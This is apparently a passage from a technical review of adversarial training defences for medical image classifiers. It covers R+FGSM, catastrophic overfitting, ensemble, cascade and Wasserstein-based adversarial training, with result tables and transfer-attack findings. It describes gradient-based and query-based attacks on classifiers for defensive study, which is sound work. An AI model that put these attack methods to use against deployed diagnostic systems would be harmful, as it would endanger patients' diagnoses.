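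If small distortions close to the original image hide the true slope, an attacker can step away from them before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built this into a one-gradient attack, R+FGSM:

$$x' = x+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),\qquad \hat{x} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

The first step moves every pixel up or down by α at random. The second moves each pixel by the remaining ε − α, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient at the new point. The experiments use α = ε/2. A pixel therefore ends ε from its original value if both moves have the same direction and returns to that value if they don't, so only about half of the pixels change.

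Adding a random start to the Step-LL attack raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. A two-step iterative attack raised it less, to 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image. The random start also raised the error of the undefended network, from 69.6% to 80.0%. However, the resulting adversarial images transferred less well to other models, so the random start mainly helps a white-box attacker.

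On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of about 77/255, a network trained on R+FGSM images classified over 90% of R+FGSM images correctly but only 18.0% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Later research on faster training found a more abrupt form of the same failure, called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes it as a sudden fall in accuracy against PGD to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, show it after 20 epochs of plain FGSM training on a ResNet-18. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and also affects PGD training. A team that monitors only FGSM accuracy would mistake the collapse for progress, so single-step training needs a PGD test on held-out scans after every epoch.

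The random starting point that Wong and colleagues used reduces the risk, but it also weakens the adversarial images used in training. Suppose the budget is 8/255, the random start moves each pixel by anything from −8 to +8 levels, and the gradient step then moves it 8 levels in one direction. If the random move was in the same direction, the total exceeds the budget and the software cuts it back to 8. If it was in the opposite direction, the two partly cancel and the pixel ends, on average, 4 levels from its original value. The overall average is 6 levels, the same figure that Zhao and colleagues measured. Against a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, the randomised attack succeeded on 42.4% of images and plain FGSM on 48.5%.

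Another remedy, N-FGSM, adds larger noise and removes the limit on the total change. This keeps the attack strong, but it lowers clean accuracy and lets a pixel move by up to 24 levels under a nominal budget of 8. GradAlign penalises the network when its gradients at the original and altered images point in different directions, which targets the distortion directly but needs extra gradient computations. Zhao and colleagues vary the step for each image, lengthening it when the random move and the gradient disagree and shortening it when they agree. They report better clean and robust accuracy than earlier fast methods on three datasets of everyday images, with almost no extra computation.

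Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to a few "abnormal" training images on which the attack lowers the loss. These images appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevents it. This closely fits Tramèr's account, because the scan with the dip in its loss is such an image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger in the input, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the network's weights. There are now so many competing remedies that *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) provides a framework for comparing them fairly.

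### Borrowing adversarial examples from fixed networks

All these remedies compute the training attack on the network being trained, so that network still influences how strong the attack is. Ensemble adversarial training reduces this influence by also training on images altered to attack outside networks. Such images often fool other networks too, so they approximate the worst case for the network being trained. The procedure has four steps.

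1. The team chooses several networks that ordinary training has already fitted to the same task, and freezes their parameters. These are the fixed source models.
2. For each batch, the software picks one source at random, either a fixed model or the current version of the network in training.
3. It computes one-step altered images on that source for half the batch and leaves the other half unaltered.
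4. It runs the mixed batch through the network in training, with the correct labels, and updates that network alone.

Ensemble adversarial training produces a single classifier that takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. The "ensemble" is the set of networks that supply altered images, and the team can discard them after training. The fixed source networks are undefended in Tramèr's version, whereas cascade adversarial training uses one that has already had adversarial training.

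Tramèr and colleagues used ensemble adversarial training on two Inception v3 networks. One had two fixed source models, an Inception v3 and a ResNet with 50 layers, and the other had these two plus an Inception ResNet v2. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 with two fixed sources. They tested with three networks held out of training, so the results measure protection against attackers whose source models the defender had not seen.

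Software can compute the fixed networks' gradients once for the whole training set and store them. With two fixed sources, only one batch in three then needs a fresh attack. Tramèr's team did not store the gradients but fitted all the networks in memory, which forced them to use smaller batches. Training took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for the single-step Inception v3. The smaller batches and the harder images both contributed to the delay.

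A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples remains vulnerable to new ones. Ensemble training partly reintroduces this weakness because the adversarial images from each fixed source model stay essentially the same across epochs. Only the batches attacked using the current network adapt to its changing weaknesses, and those attacks take just one step.

### Results on ImageNet and MNIST

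The table gives error rates at 16/255. The last column shows the highest error caused by any of 20 transfer attacks. Each attack paired one of five methods, including PGD, with one of the three held-back networks or an ensemble of all three.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
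| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

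Compared with single-step training, ensemble training cut the worst transfer error by about seven percentage points on both designs and raised the error on unaltered images by 0.4 to 2.2 points. The third fixed source lowered the transfer error only slightly, from 34.0% to 33.4%, but raised the white-box error from 30.0% to 43.3%, because only a quarter of the batches, instead of a third, used the current network. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that the variety of sources matters less.

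Ensemble adversarial training also reduced gradient masking. The ratio of one-step to iterative loss, which had fallen to 7% under single-step training, was 13% with two fixed source models and 18% with three, close to the undefended network's 19%. A two-step iterative attack was again stronger than the random-start attack, as expected when gradients are informative.

A competition at the 2017 NIPS conference independently tested the method. The organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence, without giving attackers access to the models. Tramèr's Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the first round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy images; the runner-up scored 89.9%. The team then released the network, and most of the top final entries built on it. The overall winner, which removed noise from images before classification, fell to 11.8%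 accuracy against some attacks despite its high average. The best entry by worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed each image before passing it to Tramèr's network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

The gains on MNIST were less uniform. For one design, a single fixed source cut the worst transfer error from 29.3% to 17.2%, and three sources cut it to 14.5%. For a fully connected network, one fixed source raised the error from 32.5% to 38.6%, and three lowered it only to 29.8%. That network was already nearly linear, so single-step training had caused less masking for the fixed sources to correct.

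### What the theorem guarantees

Tramèr and colleagues support the method with a theorem borrowed from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on data from one source and face data from another. Informally, if the finished network is robust to the attackers used in training, its error against a future black-box attacker is bounded, provided that this attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the training ones. The formal version considers training on N images altered by k fixed attackers, A₁ to A_k, and a future attacker A*. With probability at least 1 − η,

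$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\hat{R}(h,\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}})-R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}},\mathcal{A}^*)+2R_N(\mathcal{H})+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\Big)$$

R̂ is a network's average loss on the altered training images, and R is its expected loss on the future attacker's images. The left side is the largest gap between the two over all networks h in the class 𝓗. The last two terms on the right shrink as the training set grows. The Rademacher complexity, R_N(𝓗), measures how easily networks in the class can fit random labels.

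The discrepancy, disc, expresses the condition on future attackers. For each training attacker and any two networks in the class, it compares how often the networks agree on that attacker's images with how often they agree on the future attacker's images. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of networks, averaged over the training attackers. It is small when networks rank in much the same order of robustness against the future attack as against the training attacks.

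Nobody can measure the discrepancy for an attacker who has not yet appeared, and it is likely to be large for deep networks. If a class of networks is flexible enough to contain two that agree on every training attack but disagree on most examples from the new one, its discrepancy is close to 1 and the bound rules out almost nothing. The theorem is more useful for choosing which attacks to train on, since the protection carries over only to similar attacks. The evidence for protection in practice comes from the experiments.

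### Attacks outside its scope

Ensemble training does not protect against a white-box attacker who uses several steps or a random start. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates under these attacks similar to those of the single-step network, which misclassified 64.8% of images under the random-start attack. The 27.0% in the table therefore applies only while the parameters stay secret. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model, including an insider at the hospital or the vendor, faces a much weaker defence.

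Attackers who query the classifier are also outside the scope of ensemble adversarial training. If the system returns a confidence score, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording how the score changes. For a greyscale scan of 224 × 224 pixels, the simplest version takes more than 50,000 queries, which should stand out in an access log. This method fails if the system returns only a diagnosis, but other query attacks need only the label. Tramèr and colleagues left query attacks to future work.

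They also did not test attackers who train a separate network to generate altered images, but cite a 2018 study by Xiao and colleagues in which ensemble training withstood such attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, often better than training on iterative attacks did. Adversarial training in general remains vulnerable to changes outside the budget. On MNIST, rotating each digit by 20° before an iterative attack cut the accuracy of Mądry's PGD-trained network to 65%, though the network misclassified fewer than 5% of digits that were only rotated.

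### Averaging several trained networks

One defence for lung scans uses both an ensemble and adversarial training, and so could be mistaken for ensemble adversarial training. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020) trained three convolutional networks to predict whether a lung nodule was malignant, using a subset of cases from the National Lung Screening Trial. The networks' accuracies on unaltered images were 75.1%, 75.5% and 76%. FGSM reduced them to 46.4%, 39.24% and 39.71%, while a one-pixel attack reduced them only to 72.15%, 73% and 73%.

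The defence combined networks trained from different random starting weights and added adversarial images to the training set. It reached 82.27% after FGSM and 81.43% after the one-pixel attack. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems* (Paul, Goldgof and colleagues, 2023), the patent for the method, describes training several networks on original and attacked images, giving each of them the incoming scan, combining their probabilities, and labelling the scan from the combined result.

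Paul's defence differs from Tramèr's method because it uses the ensemble at diagnosis. Every network must run on every scan, and their combined vote determines the classification. In Tramèr's method, one network makes the diagnosis, and the others only supply altered images beforehand for its training. Neither feature of Paul's defence requires fixed outside sources of altered images, so the defence does not necessarily break the link between a network and the attacks generated from it during training. A team could combine the two approaches by training each voting network with Tramèr's procedure.

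Paul's ensemble was more accurate under attack than any single network had been on unaltered images. Averaging several networks often improves diagnosis even without an attack, which may explain part of the gain. The attack may also have been weak against the combined vote. An attacker with access to all the networks can compute the gradient of their averaged output almost as directly as that of one network, so measuring how much protection the vote adds requires a many-step attack on that average.

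### Source models for a hospital classifier

For a hospital, meeting the theorem's condition depends on which networks an outside attacker could build and whether the training sources are at least as strong. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, studied what makes attacks transfer between medical classifiers. They used retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, chest X-rays, and patches of lymph node tissue that might contain breast cancer. On each dataset they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, some pre-trained on ImageNet and others trained from random weights, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD examples computed on other networks.

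Their budget was 0.02 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, or about 2.6/255, the largest at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. As a control, they shuffled the positions of the pixel changes. This shuffled noise barely affected the classifiers at that budget, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes. The table gives AUROC for target classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet, averaged over both attacks and both network designs.

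| Attacker's source model | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, also pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, random starting weights | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Other design, also pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Other design, random starting weights | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

For attacks on retinal photographs, shared pre-training mattered more than shared design. Attacks made on a network of a different design that was also pre-trained on ImageNet did far more damage (0.24) than attacks made on one of the same design that started from random weights (0.80). Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks err in similar places because they retain some of what they learned from ImageNet. The effect was strongest where pre-training improved diagnosis most. Pre-training did not improve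 diagnosis on lymph-node patches, and there attacks transferred better between two networks of the same design when both started from random weights.

Attacks also transferred better when the source and target networks shared training data. For networks trained from random weights, adversarial images made with a source of the same design, trained on the same retinal photographs, reduced the target's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44. When the source was trained on an equally large set of different patients, the AUROC fell only to 0.56. The gap was wider on lymph-node patches, where the values were 0.41 and 0.67. However, a small private data set does not reliably protect a classifier. The AUROC of a pre-trained retinal classifier fine-tuned on about 3,900 images fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the attacker used a pre-trained source trained on ten times as many images from other patients.

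A hospital that fine-tunes an ImageNet network should therefore include ImageNet networks among its fixed sources. Sources trained from random weights would generate much weaker attacks than an outsider could produce, so a network that resists them all could still fail against an outsider's attack. At least one source should share the target's design, since that gave the strongest attack in all three domains. Others should use different common designs, because Tramèr and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, images transferred from other designs can do more damage than the network's own one-step attack.

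The hospital should train some of these sources on its own scans, because an outsider who cannot obtain those scans will usually have a weaker source, as the theorem's condition requires. If the classifier relies on a public collection such as ChestX-Ray14, the attacker can match the data exactly, and this advantage disappears. The hospital should also keep some networks out of training, as Tramèr's team did, and use them only to measure transfer attacks. Bortsova's experiments used undefended classifiers, so these recommendations are inferences from how attacks transfer, and neither study has confirmed them with an ensemble-trained medical classifier.

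Bortsova and colleagues recommend making the target harder to imitate, as a supplement to explicit defences. They advise developers of security-critical systems to avoid standard designs, public data and pre-training where they can, and to withhold details of the design while still publishing how they evaluated the system. For retinal photographs, however, starting from random weights instead of pre-trained ones lowered the AUROC on unaltered images from 0.94 to 0.86. Ensemble training would let a hospital keep the pre-trained network and train it against the attacks that pre-training makes easier.

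## Cascade adversarial training

Cascade adversarial training uses multi-step adversarial images computed on a network that has already been adversarially trained. Ensemble adversarial training uses one-step images computed on undefended networks, and the resulting classifier still fails against a white-box attacker who takes several steps. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) proposed the cascade method in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, after testing how well adversarial examples computed on one kind of network fool another.

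### Transfer between defended and undefended networks

The team trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, some with ordinary training and others, which the paper calls defended, with the single-step adversarial training of Kurakin and colleagues. But a multi-step white-box attack at 16/255 still cut the accuracy of one such defended network to 0.0%. In the transfer tests, the source and target networks started from different random weights. The multi-step attack was PGD without the random start, and it moved each pixel by one brightness level per step for 20 steps. The table gives the target's accuracy at 16/255, so a low figure means the attack transferred well.

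| Target network | One-step images, undefended source | One-step images, defended source | Multi-step images, undefended source | Multi-step images, defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| Defended | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

Multi-step adversarial images transferred well between two undefended networks and between two defended ones, but poorly between a defended network and an undefended one. Swapping the sources and targets gave the same pattern. Na and colleagues also compared the pixel changes and found that those from two defended networks resembled each other. Testing the defended network only with images from undefended sources would have overstated its accuracy under transfer attack by 27 percentage points.

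One-step images, by contrast, were more effective against both targets when they were made on the undefended network. Na's explanation is that adversarial training turns the gradient at the original image towards a weaker adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem in their ImageNet networks.

Later studies support part of this pattern. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran a range of black-box attacks on ImageNet at 4/255. When the target network was undefended, attacks succeeded more often with undefended source models than with defended ones, by 35 percentage points on average. When the target was defended, defended sources did better by about 6 points. Attacks on defended targets still rarely succeeded. The best attack, which also queries the target, fooled the strongest defence on 12.6% of images with defended sources and 1.3% without them.

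Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used a larger budget of 16/255 and found that attacks from defended sources were stronger against every target. Images from defended sources reduced accuracy to 13.2% on defended networks and 26.6% on undefended ones, while images from undefended sources reduced it to 48.1% and 32.9%, respectively. The budget probably explains the disagreement with Na over undefended targets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that changes of 16/255 can damage an image enough to confuse many networks, whether or not they share a weakness. At 4/255, their PGD images from a defended ResNet-50 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and images from the undefended network fooled the defended one 0.4% of the time. Transfer between defended networks of different designs averaged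 5.8%. The best-supported finding is that undefended sources are weak against defended networks.

The pattern also weakened in Na's own deeper networks. A defended 110-layer ResNet kept 73.2% accuracy against multi-step images from another defended network and 70.5% against images from an undefended one, so the defended source no longer produced the stronger attack. Pixel changes from the two networks became less similar as depth increased, unless the networks had started from the same weights. Na's team therefore starts the source and the network in training from the same weights.

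### The training procedure

1. The team trains a network for ten epochs and saves its weights as a common starting point.
2. From those weights, it trains a first network with single-step adversarial training.
3. It freezes the first network and runs the multi-step attack on the training images, at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255.
4. It returns to the saved weights and trains a second network. The altered images in each batch are a random mix of the multi-step images from step 3 and one-step images computed on the second network itself.
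5. It keeps the second network as the classifier and no longer needs the first.

Na's settings use 1.25 attack steps per brightness level of budget, so preparing all 16 versions of an image takes about 170 gradient computations. Standard adversarial training with ten attack steps uses that many for each image in 17 passes through the data, and Na's networks trained for far longer than that. However, as in ensemble training, the images from the fixed source stay the same while the second network trains.

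### The loss and its embedding term

Na's team combined the cascade with a second idea, which it calls low-level similarity learning: a scan and its altered copy should produce nearly the same internal result. For a batch of m images, k of them altered, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m-k} L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(\hat{x}_i,y_i)\right)+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{k}L_{\text{dist}}(\hat{E}_i,E_i)$$

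The first part is a weighted average of the cross-entropy loss on unaltered images x and altered images x̂. With the CIFAR-10 settings (m = 128, k = 64, λ = 0.3), the altered images carry 23% of the weight. In the second part, E and Ê are the embeddings of an image and its altered copy, taken as the raw class scores just before the softmax. Applying this second term to earlier layers worked less well. The term needs both versions of an image in the same batch, whereas Kurakin's method replaces the original with the altered copy.

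The distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two embeddings:

$$L_{\text{dist}}(\hat{E}_i,E_i)=\lVert \hat{E}_i-E_i\rVert_2^2$$

The bidirectional and pivot forms of the loss share this formula but differ in which embeddings training can change. Suppose a scan with a collapsed lung has a raw score of 1.5 for disease and 0 for health, and an attack lowers the disease score to −0.5. The squared distance between the two embeddings is 4. The bidirectional form raises the altered scan's disease score and lowers the original's until they meet, so the network can reduce the loss partly by becoming less sure of a correct diagnosis. The pivot form keeps the original's embedding fixed and changes only the altered one. On MNIST, the two forms reached almost the same accuracy under multi-step attack (88.5% and 88.9%). The CIFAR-10 experiments used the pivot form.

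The weight λ₂ sets how strongly the term pulls the embeddings together. In tests on 20-layer networks, raising it increased accuracy on multi-step images and lowered accuracy on unaltered ones, and training diverged when λ₂ exceeded 0.3. The pull also shrinks the embeddings, so the scores for different classes eventually overlap. Na's team recommends very high values only where strong attacks are likely, and used 0.0001 for its main results. That value may need adjusting for a different batch size, because the embedding term is a sum over the altered images, not an average, and weakens when a batch holds fewer of them.

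### What the cascade adds and what the embedding term adds

Na's team trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with each part alone and with both. The table gives accuracy, except in the last two columns, which report results for the Carlini–Wagner attack. This attack searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong answer. It is slow, so the team ran it on 100 images and counted those for which it found no such change within the budget.

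| Training | Unaltered | One-step, 16/255 | Multi-step, 2/255 | Multi-step, 4/255 | Carlini–Wagner, 2/255 | Carlini–Wagner, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step only | 92.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 25 | 4 |
| With embedding term | 92.3% | 91.6% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 32 | 7 |
| With cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% | 20 | 5 |
| With both | 91.5% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 42.5% | 27 | 15 |

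Against the multi-step attack at 4/255, the embedding term alone added 11.7 points, the cascade alone added 24.2, and the two together added 33.3. The gains are nearly additive, and the cascade contributes about twice as much. On MNIST, which was easier, the embedding term alone raised accuracy against multi-step images from 60.2% to 88.9% at about 77/255.

The Carlini–Wagner results cast doubt on the larger share of the improvement attributed to the cascade. With the cascade alone, the model classified 5 of 100 images correctly at 4/255, compared with 4 without it, and did slightly worse than the baseline at 2/255. With so few images, differences this small could be chance, but a real gain of 24 points would have shown. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to the attack that supplied the training images. Only the combination did clearly better at 4/255. *Obfuscated Gradients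 Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined the defence and reported 16% accuracy at a budget of 3.8/255.

The experiments also don't fully separate the effect of cascade training from that of the embedding term. Both cascade networks trained on multi-step adversarial images computed on the network with the embedding term, so that term may have contributed to the results in the cascade-only row. No run used images computed on a network with plain single-step training.

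### The fall in one-step accuracy

Accuracy against one-step images at 16/255 fell from 95.2% to 66.7% with the cascade and to 69.1% with both parts. Na's team reports this drop as a drawback of the method and concludes that it is hard to train one network to resist both kinds of attack.

But the baseline was less robust than its 95.2% accuracy under attack suggests. That figure is higher than the network's 92.3% on unaltered images, so the attack made images easier to classify instead of harder. Kurakin's team had called this effect label leaking. In a 20-layer network, Na and colleagues found that the gradient at the original image and the gradient at its one-step copy could point in slightly opposite directions, so a longer step along the first gradient lowered the loss. Cascade training weakened the effect, so some of the apparent loss of robustness comes from the one-step attack working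 properly again.

The repair was incomplete. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 16/255, so the network with both parts cannot have a true robust accuracy above 42.5% at 16/255. The one-step test gave 69.1%, which is at least 26.6 points too high. For Mądry's PGD-trained network, the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks was only about six points, with both at 8/255.

Transfer attacks gave a more favourable result. Na's team attacked each 110-layer network at 16/255 with multi-step images from seven differently trained sources. The worst accuracy was 27.9% for single-step training, 39.6% with the embedding term, 56.4% with the cascade and 63.9% with both. The cascade-only network's lowest accuracy came against the undefended source, where the single-step network had kept 70.5%. Training on images from a defended source had made the network more vulnerable to images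 from an undefended one. The team suggests generating the multi-step training images from several sources, some of them undefended.

### Adversarial model cascades

*Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* (Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues, 2018) describes a different method with a similar name. It trains a chain of models, starting with an undefended one, and deploys only the last. Each later model inherits the previous model's weights and trains against a new type of attack, in the order FGSM, virtual adversarial perturbation (which disturbs the predicted probabilities), an elastic-net attack (which penalises two measures of the change's size) and PGD. Because later models tend to lose robustness to earlier attacks, each stage makes 80% of its altered images with the new attack and the rest with the old ones.

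In the main version of Vijaykeerthy and colleagues' method, the model being trained generates its own adversarial examples, with no frozen, defended source network. This is standard adversarial training extended to several attacks in turn, so it does not meet the definition of cascade adversarial training. Another version takes the examples from a proxy, a separate network that learns to copy the target's answers. This version is closer to the definition, and the paper describes the proxy as already defended, but the proxy is trained by copying and not on adversarial examples. Na's second network also learns from the first only through altered images, whereas Vijaykeerthy and colleagues pass weights down the chain and found performance "dismal" when they stopped doing so.

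The chain mainly broadened protection. On CIFAR-10, under white-box PGD at about 26/255, a model trained only against FGSM misclassified 95.1% of images, a model trained only against PGD misclassified 63.5%, and the chain's final model misclassified 62.5%. Doubling the attack's budget and number of steps raised the final model's error to 97.6%.

### What a medical version would need

Na's team tested cascade training on handwritten digits and small photographs, and no study appears to have applied it to medical images. The closest study, *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, instead retrained a classifier repeatedly against patterns that each fool it on many images.

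A hospital would first need a defended source network, which is the difficult part when the dataset is small. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) argue in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* that the scarcity of labelled medical images significantly limits how well adversarial robustness carries over to new cases. Scarcity could also spoil the cascade through overfitting. An overfitted source resists attacks on its own training scans, so the multi-step attack finds only weak changes to the scans from which the second network learns. Early stopping would help. The hospital could also split its scans in two, train a source on each half, and attack each scan using the source that was not trained on it, though each source would then have even less data.

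A large public collection is a better starting point. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found almost no loss of diagnostic performance on chest X-rays when the training set was large and the network used separate batch normalization for real and adversarial images. A team could train the source that way and fine-tune it on local scans. It can easily measure transfer on held-out scans, so it should not choose between candidate sources by robust accuracy alone. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and sampled one from each tenth of the ranking. A source's robustness did not reliably predict how well its adversarial images transferred, though ten models are too few to rule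 out a moderate link.

Starting both networks from the same public ImageNet weights would be an easy way to follow Na's advice on initialization. But an outside attacker can download those weights too, and Bortsova and colleagues showed that shared pre-training helps attacks transfer. The attacker's network will probably also be undefended, and Na's cascade-only network was weak against attacks from undefended networks, so the hospital should also train on adversarial images from such networks.

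The case for cascade adversarial training in medicine is weak. The method avoids running a multi-step attack at every update, but a hospital fine-tuning on a few thousand scans usually has enough compute to run these attacks. A team that trains its source network with PGD already has a defended classifier, and would need to show that the second network is better.

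## Principled adversarial training

Principled adversarial training comes with a guarantee that developers can compute, unlike the standard, ensemble and cascade methods. Those methods limit the change to each image, and the evidence for them comes from the attacks that researchers tried. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) replaced the per-image limit with a penalty on every change and derived an upper bound on the average loss that any attacker can cause while the average change stays small. The bound applies to a collection of scans, not to one patient's scan, and it requires a smooth network.

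### The distance between two collections of scans

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training scans, which prepares a network for new scans from the same distribution. Sinha's method prepares it for every distribution P within a distance ρ of the original distribution P₀:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,z)\big]$$

Here z is a scan together with its label, and "sup" means the largest value that the expression can approach. W_c is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the transport distance. Imagine turning one collection of scans into another by altering scans individually. Each alteration has a cost, and the distance is the average cost per scan under the cheapest plan:

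$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big]$$

M is a plan that pairs scans in P with scans in Q, Π(P, Q) is the set of all such plans, and "inf" takes the lowest average cost over them. For classifiers, Sinha and colleagues define the cost c as the sum of the squared pixel changes and make it infinite if the label changes, so the attacker can alter the pixels but not the true diagnosis. Suppose a collection has four scans, and an attacker changes 100 pixels of one scan by 0.1 each. The cost for that scan is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the distance between the old and new collections is 1/4 = 0.25.

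Developers can choose the transport cost to suit the threat. For example, an infinite cost for changing pixels outside a small fixed region models an attacker who can alter only that region.

### Replacing the limit with a price

A limit on the total distance is hard to work with, because the attacker has to divide it among all the scans and the best change to one scan depends on the changes to the others. Sinha and colleagues therefore dropped the limit and charged the attacker a price γ for each unit of distance:

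$$\min_\theta\ \sup_P\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,z)\big]-\gamma\,W_c(P,P_0)\Big\}$$

With a price, the attacker can treat each scan separately. A plan that moves a scan from z₀ to z contributes the loss at z minus γc(z, z₀), and this amount does not depend on any other scan. The best plan sends every scan to its own best destination, so the search over distributions reduces to an average over scans of

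$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

Training minimises this average. The same quantity gives a bound for the original problem. For any distribution P, the average loss minus γW_c(P, P₀) is at most the average of φ. If P lies within distance ρ, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,z)\big]\le\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big]$$

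This bound holds for every penalty γ, and its lowest value over all γ equals the true worst case. A smaller γ corresponds to a stronger attacker, who can make larger changes.

### How far each scan moves

A one-dimensional example shows how the penalty works. Suppose a single number describes each scan, and the loss rises with slope g as that number increases. A shift of δ raises the loss by gδ and incurs a penalty of γδ², so the attacker maximises gδ − γδ². The best shift is g/(2γ), and the gain after subtracting the penalty is g²/(4γ). The table shows two scans with γ = 2.

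| Scan | Slope g | Shift | Rise in loss | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The attacker shifts scan A eight times as far as scan B because the same shift raises the loss more on scan A. The average squared shift is 0.51, and the average loss rises by 2.03. No attacker with the same average squared shift could raise the average loss on these two scans any further.

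If each scan instead had its own budget and could shift by at most √0.51 ≈ 0.71, the two losses would rise by 2.85 and 0.36, an average of 1.60. An attacker who can divide a shared budget between scans is therefore stronger than one who faces the same limit on every scan.

In a real image, Sinha's attacker changes each pixel in proportion to that pixel's gradient, so it concentrates on the most influential pixels and may change some of them by a visible amount. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, however small its gradient.

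### Why the loss must be smooth and the price high

The loss in the example is linear. Suppose instead that it curves upward, so that a shift of δ raises it by gδ + hδ²/2. With g = 4, γ = 2 and h = 3, the best shift grows from 1 to 4. At h = 4, the penalty γδ² no longer grows faster than the loss, so the attacker always gains by increasing the shift. Restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 would limit the shift, but the loss could then have several peaks within the allowed range, and gradient steps might settle on a low one.

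The guarantee requires two conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the image changes at a rate of at most K. The penalty weight γ must also be at least K, so that the loss minus the penalty for altering the image has a single peak. Gradient ascent then approaches that peak quickly, and the developer knows that no altered image elsewhere has a higher penalized loss.

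Most medical classifiers fail the smoothness condition because they use ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite K exists. Sinha and colleagues also show that finding the worst change within fixed pixel limits is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They replace ReLUs with exponential linear units (ELUs), which behave the same way for positive inputs but bend smoothly for negative ones.

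ResNet-50, the architecture of the three classifiers that Finlayson's team attacked, uses ReLUs. A hospital would have to replace them before the guarantee could apply. Public ImageNet weights would then no longer fit the network exactly, so the hospital would probably need to repeat much of the pre-training.

### One update

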